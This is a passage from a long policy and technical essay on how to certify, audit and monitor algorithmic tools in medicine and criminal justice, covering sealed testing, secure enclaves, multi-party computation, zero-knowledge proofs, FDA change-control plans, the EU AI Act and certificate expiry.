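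The certifier should also keep its full evidence for as long as someone might contest a result, and its contract with the vendor should allow it to obey a court order for disclosure.

Even a detailed certificate can't replace a defendant's own examination, because a certifier that finished its work two years earlier can't have checked how the program was used in the defendant's case. The laboratory may have used a newer version of the program, or the analyst may have told it to assume three contributors when there were four. A defence expert also has a reason to keep looking for errors after a certifier would have been satisfied, as the review of FST showed. If the certifier's report is confidential, the defendant can't question how the certifier reached its conclusion.

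## Technical ways to audit a model without revealing it

Protective orders and confidentiality agreements work only if the people who see a secret keep it. Technical methods can reduce how much anyone has to see. For example, a certifier can test a program without reading its code, and a vendor can prove a fact about a model without handing the model over. Some methods allow a deeper examination than others, and experts disagree about how deep it needs to be.

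### What each level of access can establish

With *black-box access*, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, which is enough to measure a sepsis alert's sensitivity and false positive rate. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the confidence scores that Levy and Perl's failure-rate test requires. With *white-box access*, the auditor can study the model's parameters and experiment on them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats access to code, training data and the company's own test results as a separate category, *outside-the-box access*.

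"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. A scan reader or chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a tester may never find the rare one that makes it fail. A company that knows the tests can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a medical chatbot doesn't reveal a lethal dose, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the model is safe or a filter deleted its answer.

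White-box access helps auditors find rare failures because they can calculate *gradients*, which measure how the output would change if each pixel of an image became slightly lighter or darker. They can then choose changes to a scan that push the model towards a wrong answer, instead of altering pixels at random. Auditors can also briefly retrain a language model to check whether it still has abilities that its maker tried to remove. Outside-the-box access is often most useful for explaining a fault. Researchers could measure the poor accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model from outside, but they needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis to understand the cause.

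Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It told legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues more carefully that black-box access is the minimum for any auditor and that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Test results are evidence about the system itself, the same test works on products built in different ways, and an auditor can repeat it at little expense. The paper accepts that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

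That reply is right for most of the criteria a certifier would set, such as a minimum sensitivity, because an outcome test directly measures what is being certified. But black-box access gives much weaker support for a claim that a system almost never does something. For example, a defence expert discovered the hidden function in New York's DNA program FST only by reading the code.

### A sealed model and secret test cases

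The simplest way to protect both sides is a test service, which could work as follows:

1. The service collects test cases and never publishes them.
2. The vendor submits its model as a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read.
3. The service runs the program on a computer with no outside connection, so that the program can't send the test cases back to the vendor.
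4. The service publishes the error rates and a *hash* of the program, a short code calculated from the whole file. Any change to the file changes the hash.

NIST already tests face recognition in much this way. The vendor submits a compiled program, which keeps its source code hidden, and never sees the test cases. Both the vendor and the people in the test images have to trust the testing service not to leak what it holds. The vendor also has to trust the service not to reverse-engineer the program, because a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the compiled version. A hash of the tested program lets a police force check that the copy it bought is the one that passed.

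Secret test cases lose their value if a vendor can submit as often as it likes. Suppose a test contains 400 cancers and a vendor submits 20 versions of a scan reader that each detect 80% of cancers in the long run. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best one will on average score nearly four percentage points too high by luck. The service should limit submissions and replace its cases regularly.

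Ordinary sealed testing gives auditors only black-box access, but Casper and colleagues describe a way to test a model's internals too. The vendor gives auditors a mock model and mock data, which they use to write tests, then submit them to run on the real model. Some results could let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, so the vendor may object to particular tests. Someone who does not work for the vendor should settle these objections, because the vendor could otherwise reject any test it expected to fail.

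### A secure enclave

An *enclave* is a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system in which an enclave takes the place of the trusted test service. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the audit program and the test cases. The audit then proceeds in four steps:

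1. The enclave starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which program is running and which key belongs to it.
2. The vendor and the auditor check that signature. The vendor encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the audit program and test cases, so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the audit and releases a single overall result.
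4. The hardware signs a record that ties the result to hashes of the model, the audit program and the test cases. The enclave publishes the record in a public log.

The auditor never sees the model, and the vendor never sees the test cases. The model can also run in an enclave later, when it serves users, with a signed record attached to each answer. A hospital could then check that an answer came from the model the auditor tested.

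Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on Amazon's enclaves. They had to compress the model to fit. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, and the enclave was about 110 times slower. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Some newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, which the researchers expect to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

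That would be manageable for a certificate, because an audit of 3,000 medical questions is small. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) builds on the same idea for AI that scores grant applications.

Everyone involved has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) points to two past attacks on Intel's enclaves, Foreshadow and Plundervolt. The parties can repeat an audit on hardware from several makers, so each can rely on the signature it trusts most. But this makes a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model and the test cases.

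### Computing on split data

A test for racial bias needs each defendant's race, which defendants may not want to give the vendor. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data.

In the simplest version, each person's race becomes a number, say 1 for Black and 0 for white, and the person's own device splits it into two random-looking shares. The vendor gets one share and a regulator gets the other. The shares add up to the original number after both parties drop any hundreds. Take three people whom the tool wrongly flagged:

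| | Vendor's share | Regulator's share | Sum without hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 63 | 38 | 1 |
| Second person | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Third person | 85 | 16 | 1 |
| Column total without hundreds | 68 | 34 | 2 |

Neither party can work out anyone's race from its own column, because every share from 0 to 99 is equally likely whatever the person's race. But if both announce their column totals, they learn that two of the three people are Black. With similar counts for everyone who was not arrested again, they can calculate the false positive rate for each group.

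This simple count requires both parties to know whom the tool flagged. To keep the model private as well, they have to split its parameters into shares and multiply shares, which takes many more messages. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), explains that this method can train a fair model, check an existing one, or verify individual decisions. The method hides people's race from both parties and the model from the regulator.

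The privacy disappears if the vendor and the regulator combine their shares. In criminal justice, where the state is also the customer, it would be better for a university or a legal defence organisation to hold the second share.

Enough people also have to agree to state their race, and they have to do so truthfully. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which adapts the method to monitor hiring software, warns that the results will be biased if some groups are less willing to take part. Defendants may well be more reluctant to take part than job applicants.

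The parties can have to exchange an enormous amount of data if any of them might cheat. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that training even an eight-layer image network this way could require transferring up to five petabytes, at a cost of $450,000. Counting errors by group, as in the table, costs far less.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

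A *cryptographic commitment* is a published value that ties the vendor to one model without revealing it. The vendor can make one by hashing the model's parameters together with a long random number. Nobody can work back from the hash to the model, and the vendor can't find a different model with the same hash. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposed using such cryptographic tools to hold automated decisions to legal standards, from loan approvals to police targeting. An organisation would commit to its decision rule in advance and later prove that it had followed the rule.

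The second part needs a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. To make one, the vendor turns every step of the model's calculation into an equation, then combines the equations into a polynomial that equals zero everywhere if they all hold. If any equation is false, the polynomial equals zero at no more than *d* points, where *d* is its degree.

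The verifier picks a point at random from *N* possibilities and checks the degree-*d* polynomial there, so a false proof passes with a probability of at most *d*/*N*. If *d* is a million and *N* is 2¹²⁸, that probability is less than 1 in 10³². Extra random numbers keep the value at that point from revealing anything about the model.

#### A risk score from certificate to courtroom

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a vendor can use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a secret model's accuracy or fairness on public data. For example, if a certifier requires that a pretrial risk score's false positive rates for Black and white defendants differ by less than five percentage points, the vendor could prove that its model meets this requirement on a public dataset.

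1. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model and to the score at which it flags a defendant.
2. The certifier then releases the test records. If it released them earlier, the vendor could train the model to give the right answers on those records. They include 1,500 Black and 1,000 white defendants who were not arrested again.
3. The vendor runs the model privately. It wrongly flags 330 of the Black defendants (22%) and 180 of the white ones (18%).
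4. The vendor proves that the committed model, run on these records, wrongly flags *A* Black and *B* white defendants such that 20 × |1,000*A* − 1,500*B*| is less than 1,500 × 1,000. This is the five-point limit written without division, which is awkward to prove. Here the left side is 1.2 million and the right side 1.5 million.
5. The certifier checks the proof. It learns that the gap is below five points, but not the model or the values of *A* and *B*.
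6. Months later, a defendant receives a score of 7. The vendor attaches a proof that the committed model gives 7 for the facts on the defendant's form.

A laptop can now produce such proofs for simple models. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proved the predictions for all 5,278 defendants' records from the COMPAS data in 0.48 seconds for a logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each fact a weight, and 1.73 seconds for a small neural network. The proof for a single defendant should take no longer, so computing time is not a valid reason for a vendor of simple risk scores to refuse to provide one.

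The defendant's lawyer could also ask for proofs of what the score would have been with one fewer conviction or a different age. That would give the defence some of what Eric Loomis wanted from COMPAS. But the answers themselves can reveal the model, even if the proofs don't. A logistic regression with ten inputs has only eleven unknown numbers, so if each answer gave the exact probability, eleven well-chosen questions would reveal them all. A score from 1 to 10 reveals less per answer, and a court could limit the number of questions.

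#### Catching a switched model

A firm might show auditors a well-behaved model and use a different one on the public. The proof attached to each score in the example prevents this, but such proofs become slow for larger models. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, replace them with random checks. Adapted to a court, their method has three stages:

1. The vendor commits to a model and proves that it is fair on a test dataset.
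2. For each defendant, the court and the vendor sign the facts and the score they exchange. The court sends the certifier a hash of both.
3. The certifier later picks some of these cases at random. The vendor must prove that each one matches its hash and that the score came from the committed model.

The vendor can't predict which cases the certifier will check. If the vendor switches models or alters records to misstate the fairness gap by *ε*, its chance of going undetected is at most (1 − *ε*/2)^*ν*, where *ν* is the number of cases checked in each group. Checking 182 cases per group gives at least a 99% chance of catching a five-point misstatement. With 3,800 cases per group, the chance of missing a one-point misstatement is at most about five in a billion.

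Franzese and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS data using a laptop. The initial proof took about 14 seconds, each answer took a quarter of a second, and auditing 7,600 answers took 83 minutes. Their method makes a model fair by setting a separate threshold for each group. American courts would be unlikely to accept separate thresholds by race, but the random checks work just as well with a single threshold.

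Franzese and colleagues assume that the person asking for the answer doesn't collude with the vendor. A police force that likes its software might collude, for instance by leaving embarrassing cases out of the record. The defence should therefore receive a signed copy of every score and be able to send its own hash to the certifier. Checking live scores can quickly establish which model is in use, but measuring its false positive rate takes longer because the certifier has to wait to learn which of the released defendants were arrested again.

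#### What proofs cost

Checking a proof normally takes seconds or less, but making one can take much longer. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a separate certificate guaranteeing that changing their race or sex would not change the decision, even if their other details were slightly different. The method works only on small networks, and Franzese and colleagues note that one had 130 parameters.

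Uddin and colleagues proved the difference in approval rates between groups of US mortgage applicants. They split 32,768 applications into 32 batches because a single calculation over more than a few thousand overflowed the proof system. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true figure for the data set aside for testing.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method can also prove facts about training data. The company commits to its data and its finished model, proves that the model was trained on that data, and then answers an auditor's questions about either. Among other audits, they demonstrated a demographic audit, which a certifier could use to check whether a skin-disease detector had learned from enough images of dark skin. They priced that audit on a set of flower photographs, which costs the same to process as a set of skin images.

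| Researchers | What they proved | Time or cost of making the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | One person's fairness certificate from a small network | 1.17 minutes on average |
| Uddin and colleagues | The approval gap on 32,768 mortgage applications | 32 proofs, under 4 seconds each |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The make-up of a training set of 1,020 images | $108 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A fairness score for a network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

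The last figure is for a fairness score, which is an upper limit on the gap. Zhang and colleagues calculate this limit from the model's parameters and a few statistics about the population. A gap can't exceed 1, or 100 percentage points, but all the limits they obtained were higher than that. For a simple COMPAS model with a gap of 0.23, the limit was 8.08, and for one with a gap of 0.02, it was 1.18. The score can help to compare similar models, but a vendor can't use it to prove that a gap is below five points.

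Proving actual predictions is still slow for software that reads scans. Franzese and colleagues estimate that proving one prediction by ResNet-101, a large image network, takes around nine minutes. At that rate, proving the results of 3,000 test scans would take almost 19 days on one machine, but a certifier could finish in a day by spreading the work over 20 machines.

Proofs for language models are much further from practical use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system takes 388 seconds to prove one pass through a model with seven billion parameters. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a more general tool that converts many common kinds of model into proofs, and *DiFR* (2025) gives its proving time as about 2,646 seconds per token on a model of the same size. *DiFR* also cites an estimate from the paper *TOPLOC* that zkLLM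 would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model if it repeated the work for every token.

The faster method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds because it checks only selected paths through the network. But it assumes that different models produce recognisably different internal values, which is a weaker basis than cryptography.

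Training is even harder to prove, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because it takes far more computation than producing a single answer and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of individual operations rather than proving a complete training run.

Uddin and colleagues see the choice between enclaves and proofs as a trade-off between speed and trust, since an enclave is faster but requires trusting its manufacturer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends proofs for occasional audits that others may need to verify later, and enclaves where people are willing to trust the hardware. Proofs suit pretrial scores well, because the models are small and a defendant may challenge the result years later. For scan readers and medical chatbots, a sealed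 test or an enclave is more realistic at present.

### How a valid proof can mislead

A proof guarantees only that the vendor did the calculation correctly on a particular dataset. In the example, the measured gap was four points, but with 2,500 people the margin of error is about three points either way, so the gap among future defendants could be seven points even if the proof is valid. The certifier would need more records or a stricter limit to rule that out.

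The choice of records can distort the result more, because a vendor that supplies its own dataset can pick people on whom its model is fair. Uddin and colleagues propose selecting the records with a random number that the company can't control, although their own tests used a fixed one. They also found that a placeholder code in the mortgage data had distorted their fairness figure and caused a proof to fail. They fixed this by committing to a published set of rules for cleaning the data. A certifier should require companies to do the same, because the way they clean their data can change the result.

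A useless model can also have a small gap. For example, a model that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero for every group. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted their simple COMPAS model so that it flagged similar shares of each ethnic group, the gap fell from 23 points to 2, but accuracy fell from 66% to 53%. The certifier should therefore require a proof of sensitivity along with the proof of fairness.

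No proof can establish that a model predicts the right thing. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a racially biased hospital score that predicted patients' costs. The company behind it could have proved that its committed model predicted those costs well, and the bias would have remained.

Wexler (2023) and her co-authors see zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to court procedures that the people who most need them often can't afford. A cheap proof that a score came from a certified model would help many defendants, but it would not have helped those whom New York's FST implicated, because the medical examiner's office could have proved that it correctly ran the program it had committed to, even though that program contained a hidden function.

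## Keeping a certificate valid after deployment

A cryptographic commitment can prove that a hospital still runs the version a certifier tested, but it can't prove that the version still works. The certificate is evidence only about how the version performed with the patients, scanners and alert threshold used in the test. Several kinds of change can make that evidence out of date.

| Change | Example | Response |
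|---|---|---|
| Drift | Patients get older, or a laboratory changes its blood test | Monitoring, with a new test if performance falls below the certified minimum |
| Update by the vendor | The maker retrains a scan reader on new images | A check against conditions agreed in advance, or a new certificate |
| New site | A rural clinic buys software tested at university hospitals | A local acceptance test |
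| New use | A county starts using a bail score at sentencing | A new certificate |
| New underlying model | An AI company replaces the language model behind a medical assistant | A repeat of the original tests before the new model answers patients |

Drift is the hardest to notice because nobody decides to cause it.

### How a sound tool comes to give mostly false alarms

Suppose a tool detects 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. A specialist clinic starts using it when 10% of its patients have the disease. The clinic then begins accepting patients without a doctor's referral, and the share with the disease falls to 2%.

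| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 27% |

One in three alerts used to be a false alarm, and now nearly three in four are, although the tool's sensitivity and false positive rate have not changed. The clinic could raise the alert threshold and miss more patients, or it could accept the false alarms, which would be reasonable if the follow-up is a blood test but much less so if it is a biopsy.

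A clinic that tracks how common the disease is can tell whether the positive predictive value fell because the disease became rarer or because the tool developed a fault. The odds that a flagged patient is ill equal the odds for the whole clinic multiplied by the sensitivity and divided by the false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the multiplier is 18. It turns odds of 1 to 9 (10%) into 2 to 1 (67%), and odds of 1 to 49 (2%) into 18 to 49 (27%). If the positive predictive value had fallen to 27% while 10% of patients still had the disease, the multiplier would have dropped to about 3.3, and the clinic should suspect the software or its input data.

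Small numbers make monitoring unreliable. At 2% prevalence, a clinic that sees 1,000 patients a month has only 20 with the disease. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the tool would miss about four of them a month instead of two, but a tool still at 90% misses four or more in 13% of months by chance. Frequent checks also increase the risk of false warnings. A clinic that tests every month at the usual 5% significance level has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false warning in a year.

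In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for monitoring methods that are statistically valid and need few confirmed diagnoses. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The FDA generally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would include much retraining. Since a law of December 2022, a maker can ask the agency to approve future changes along with the device, through a *predetermined change control plan*. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025, the plan has three parts:

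1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also says how often updates will come, whether software or people will make them, and whether they will reach every customer or only some sites.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and tell users.
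3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The maker may then make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol and the changes keep the device within its intended use. The guidance gives hypothetical examples.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable intensive-care patients | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
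| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining at particular sites for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |

In the strictest example, the ventilator maker lost the exemption because it couldn't test the change the way it had promised, even though the FDA had approved the change itself. If a maker departs from its plan and releases the change anyway, the FDA can seek an injunction or seize the product.

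In the intensive-care example, the maker must compare each new version's sensitivity with that of the original device, because small losses could otherwise add up over successive updates, as they could along a chain of predicates. A competitor that names the updated device as its predicate must also compare its product with the version from before the updates, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated one.

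The plan's main weakness is that the maker runs the tests and keeps the results in its own files. The FDA asks makers whether they will monitor performance in real use "and, if not, why is it not necessary", so a maker can argue that monitoring is unnecessary. Boubker (2022), in *When Medical Devices Have a Mind of Their Own*, judged that the FDA's original 2019 proposal put effective limits on software that keeps learning but paid too little attention to safety, patient data and cybersecurity. A certifier could improve on the plan by requiring the maker to submit the test results for every update and by repeating some of the tests itself.

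### When an updated system counts as a new one in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. As in the United States, a provider can avoid a new assessment by describing the change in advance.

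The two systems differ more in who judges the plan. A notified body will see a scan reader's plan, but the provider of a pretrial risk score will normally write the plan, assess it, and later decide whether an update falls within it. It is also hard to tell whether a change affects compliance while the detailed requirements are missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, covering providers' quality management. The rest are still in development.

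In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) uses the case of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority to show how hard it can be to judge whether a changed system is still the same. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in far more older patients than the developers planned for. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to make it fairer to older people, and adds a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's priority. Hospital engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but the explanations have become useless and many clinicians want a full reassessment.

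Under Ferrario's test, an updated system is the same system only if it does the same job, has the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and fulfils them to the same level. The new constraints and explanations changed the emergency software's commitments, so it fails the test unless the provider had planned for them. This result seems right, and a regulator who looked only at accuracy would have missed it.

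Ferrario proposes measuring the level by combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one score with a few broad bands. A fall into a lower band would prompt a reassessment, but small fluctuations within a band would not. A combined score would also let good results on one quality hide a decline in another, so a certifier should keep a separate minimum for sensitivity and a maximum for each group's error rate.

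The provider in the example had licensed its software to twelve institutions. If one of them finds a fault, the authorities need to know whether the other eleven have the same system. Ferrario finds that the Act gives no explicit test for this. This will come up often in medicine because vendors such as Epic adapt one product to each hospital's records. A certificate should therefore list the local variants it covers and the settings a buyer may change.

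### When another company controls the model

An AI medical assistant may send every patient's question to a language model that another company runs. If that company replaces the model, any of the assistant's answers may change, even though its maker has changed nothing.

Advance plans work poorly for replacements that nobody has announced, because a maker can't describe them specifically enough to test, as the FDA wants. In Europe, an unplanned replacement could well count as a substantial modification, since the AI Act's recitals give a new software architecture as an example of a change that may require reassessment. Ferrario adds that changes to generative systems are especially hard to anticipate.

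Before certifying the assistant, the certifier could require a supply contract in which the supplier promises to keep a fixed version of the model available, give notice before retiring it, and leave the maker enough time to repeat the original tests on its successor. A small maker may not be able to get those terms from a large AI company. It could instead use a model with published parameters and keep it unchanged on its own computers.

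### Acceptance tests at the hospital, police force or court

Even a good certificate can't show whether the software suits a particular hospital's scanners, patients and staff. An *acceptance test* checks this before the hospital starts relying on the software. The hospital could run the software for a few weeks without using its output in patient care, set the threshold, and write a pass mark into the contract so that it pays only if the software passes.

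Missed cases are harder to count in such a test than false alarms. In the example with 2% prevalence, 933 of every 1,000 patients get no alert, and only two of those 933 have the disease. If staff checked a random 300 of the 933, they would miss both cases nearly half the time. They would find missed cases more efficiently by waiting and looking up every patient who later received the diagnosis.

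A police force could test live face recognition by putting volunteers on the watchlist and sending them past the camera at the intended site, in ordinary crowds and poor light. A court could check a risk score's calibration on the records of people it released in earlier years.

The buyer usually pays for local checks, so wealthier hospitals do more of them. It would be fairer for the vendor to pay when its update requires a new test, and for the buyer to pay when it chooses a new use. Small hospitals and counties would still need help from a levy on vendors or a shared testing service. The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) offers a limited version of this help by letting local agencies work with the state's Judicial Council to validate pretrial tools.

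### How much monitoring happens

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some makers may monitor their products without a published plan, and some hospitals monitor the tools themselves. But a hospital choosing a tool can seldom tell from the public record whether anyone will notice if it stops working.

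The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on the market. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) report that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. They propose concentrating data collection on devices that could seriously harm patients and whose output can vary for the same input.

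For a device that adapts to new data, hospitals would periodically repeat the maker's original tests, less often as the device proved stable. Reusing the old test data is cheap, and the maker wouldn't have to show its code or see patient records. For a device whose output inherently varies, hospitals would collect errors and safety events from everyday use. Hospitals with the same device would pool summary figures in a registry, which would alert the maker and the FDA to worrying trends.

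Repeating the original tests will detect changes in the software but not in the patients, because an unchanged model will get the same results on the same scans however different the hospital's patients have become. Coleman and Pencina allow for extra tests on hospitals' own data, and a certifier should make those compulsory. The registry would also help by showing when a hospital's results were much worse than its neighbours'.

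Their scheme is voluntary. They expect makers to join because an undetected fault could lead to lawsuits, but they still list funding and incentives as unresolved. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, also recommends registries, along with evidence reviews that researchers keep updating. These measures will produce little data if the hospitals with the weakest tools stay out, so participation should be a condition of the certificate.

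#### Reporting incidents

Reports of serious injuries arrive late and leave out most errors. A radiologist who notices that the software has missed a tumour prevents the harm, and may then have no injury to report. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will track misdiagnoses that fall short of an official adverse event, and Coleman and Pencina want hospital records systems to record malfunctions that hurt nobody. Police forces should likewise record false face matches that an officer corrects after a brief conversation, because another officer may arrest someone on the basis of a similar error.

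Reports also need to reach people outside the agency. Coleman and Pencina point to an FDA reporting programme that kept many adverse events from the public until 2019.

### Outcomes that a court never sees

Monitoring depends on knowing the outcomes, and in a pretrial case the judge's decision can prevent that. Suppose 200 defendants get a high score, which is meant to indicate a 40% chance of missing court. The judge detains 150 and releases 50. Ten of those released miss court, so the observed rate is 20%, half the predicted rate.

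The score may exaggerate the risk, or the judge may have released the 50 most reliable people. Nobody can tell which, because the 150 people in jail had no chance to miss court. The true rate of missed court dates for the whole group could be anywhere from 5% (the 10 released people who missed court, out of 200) to 80% (those 10 plus all 150 in jail). A larger sample would not narrow this range as long as judges kept detaining three quarters of the group.

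Retraining a risk model can make it less accurate. If the vendor uses only the records of released defendants, the new version may underestimate the danger of high-risk people, because its data includes only the ones a judge trusted enough to release. A change in bail policy can also suddenly alter who is released, which can look like drift.

Courts that assign cases to judges at random can recover some of the missing information, because a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have detained. Repeating Dane County's randomised trial would show whether the score still influenced decisions and whether it improved them.

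### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

Under *Article 44* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and up to four for uses listed in the Act. The provider can apply to extend it. Systems that providers assess themselves have no certificate that could expire, so a European court could use an unchanged risk score for decades without an outside body examining it.

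Five years is too long to wait for the first check, since many recalls of AI devices come within a year of clearance. A better schedule would start with a review after six or twelve months, lengthen the interval if the results held up, and add an extra review after any major change.

California requires local agencies to validate each pretrial risk tool at least once every three years, using their own most recent data or, if they have none, data from a similar place in the state. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* gives the first deadline as July 2021, six months later than in the original act, and says that agencies must make the validation studies public. The rule prevents a county from relying indefinitely on a study of people in another state. To work like an expiry date, though, it would also have to make agencies stop using tools that fail validation.

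California's yearly reports, such as the Judicial Council of California's (2024), summarise what happened to people on pretrial release, but they have the same gap as any other court data.

According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the fault. The provider can appeal. A certifier in either field could suspend a certificate on any of these grounds:

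- the system's performance has fallen below the certified minimum, overall or for one group
- the maker has released a change outside the agreed plan
- a serious incident has occurred and nobody can yet explain it
- the maker or the buyers have stopped supplying monitoring data

The certifier should withdraw the certificate if the maker misses a repair deadline or turns out to have supplied false evidence. If the fault affects only some people, the certifier could restrict the certificate, for instance to use with adults.

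A hospital needs a plan for the day a certificate is suspended, because its staff may have come to depend on the AI's alerts. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. That works when an update caused the fault, but not when the patient population has changed, since the earlier version is even further out of date.

In criminal justice, withdrawing a certificate also casts doubt on past cases. If a certifier finds that DNA software has overstated its results, somebody has to trace the people convicted with its help and tell their lawyers. Laboratories can trace these cases only if they recorded which version of the software produced each result, and the certifier must work out when the fault began.
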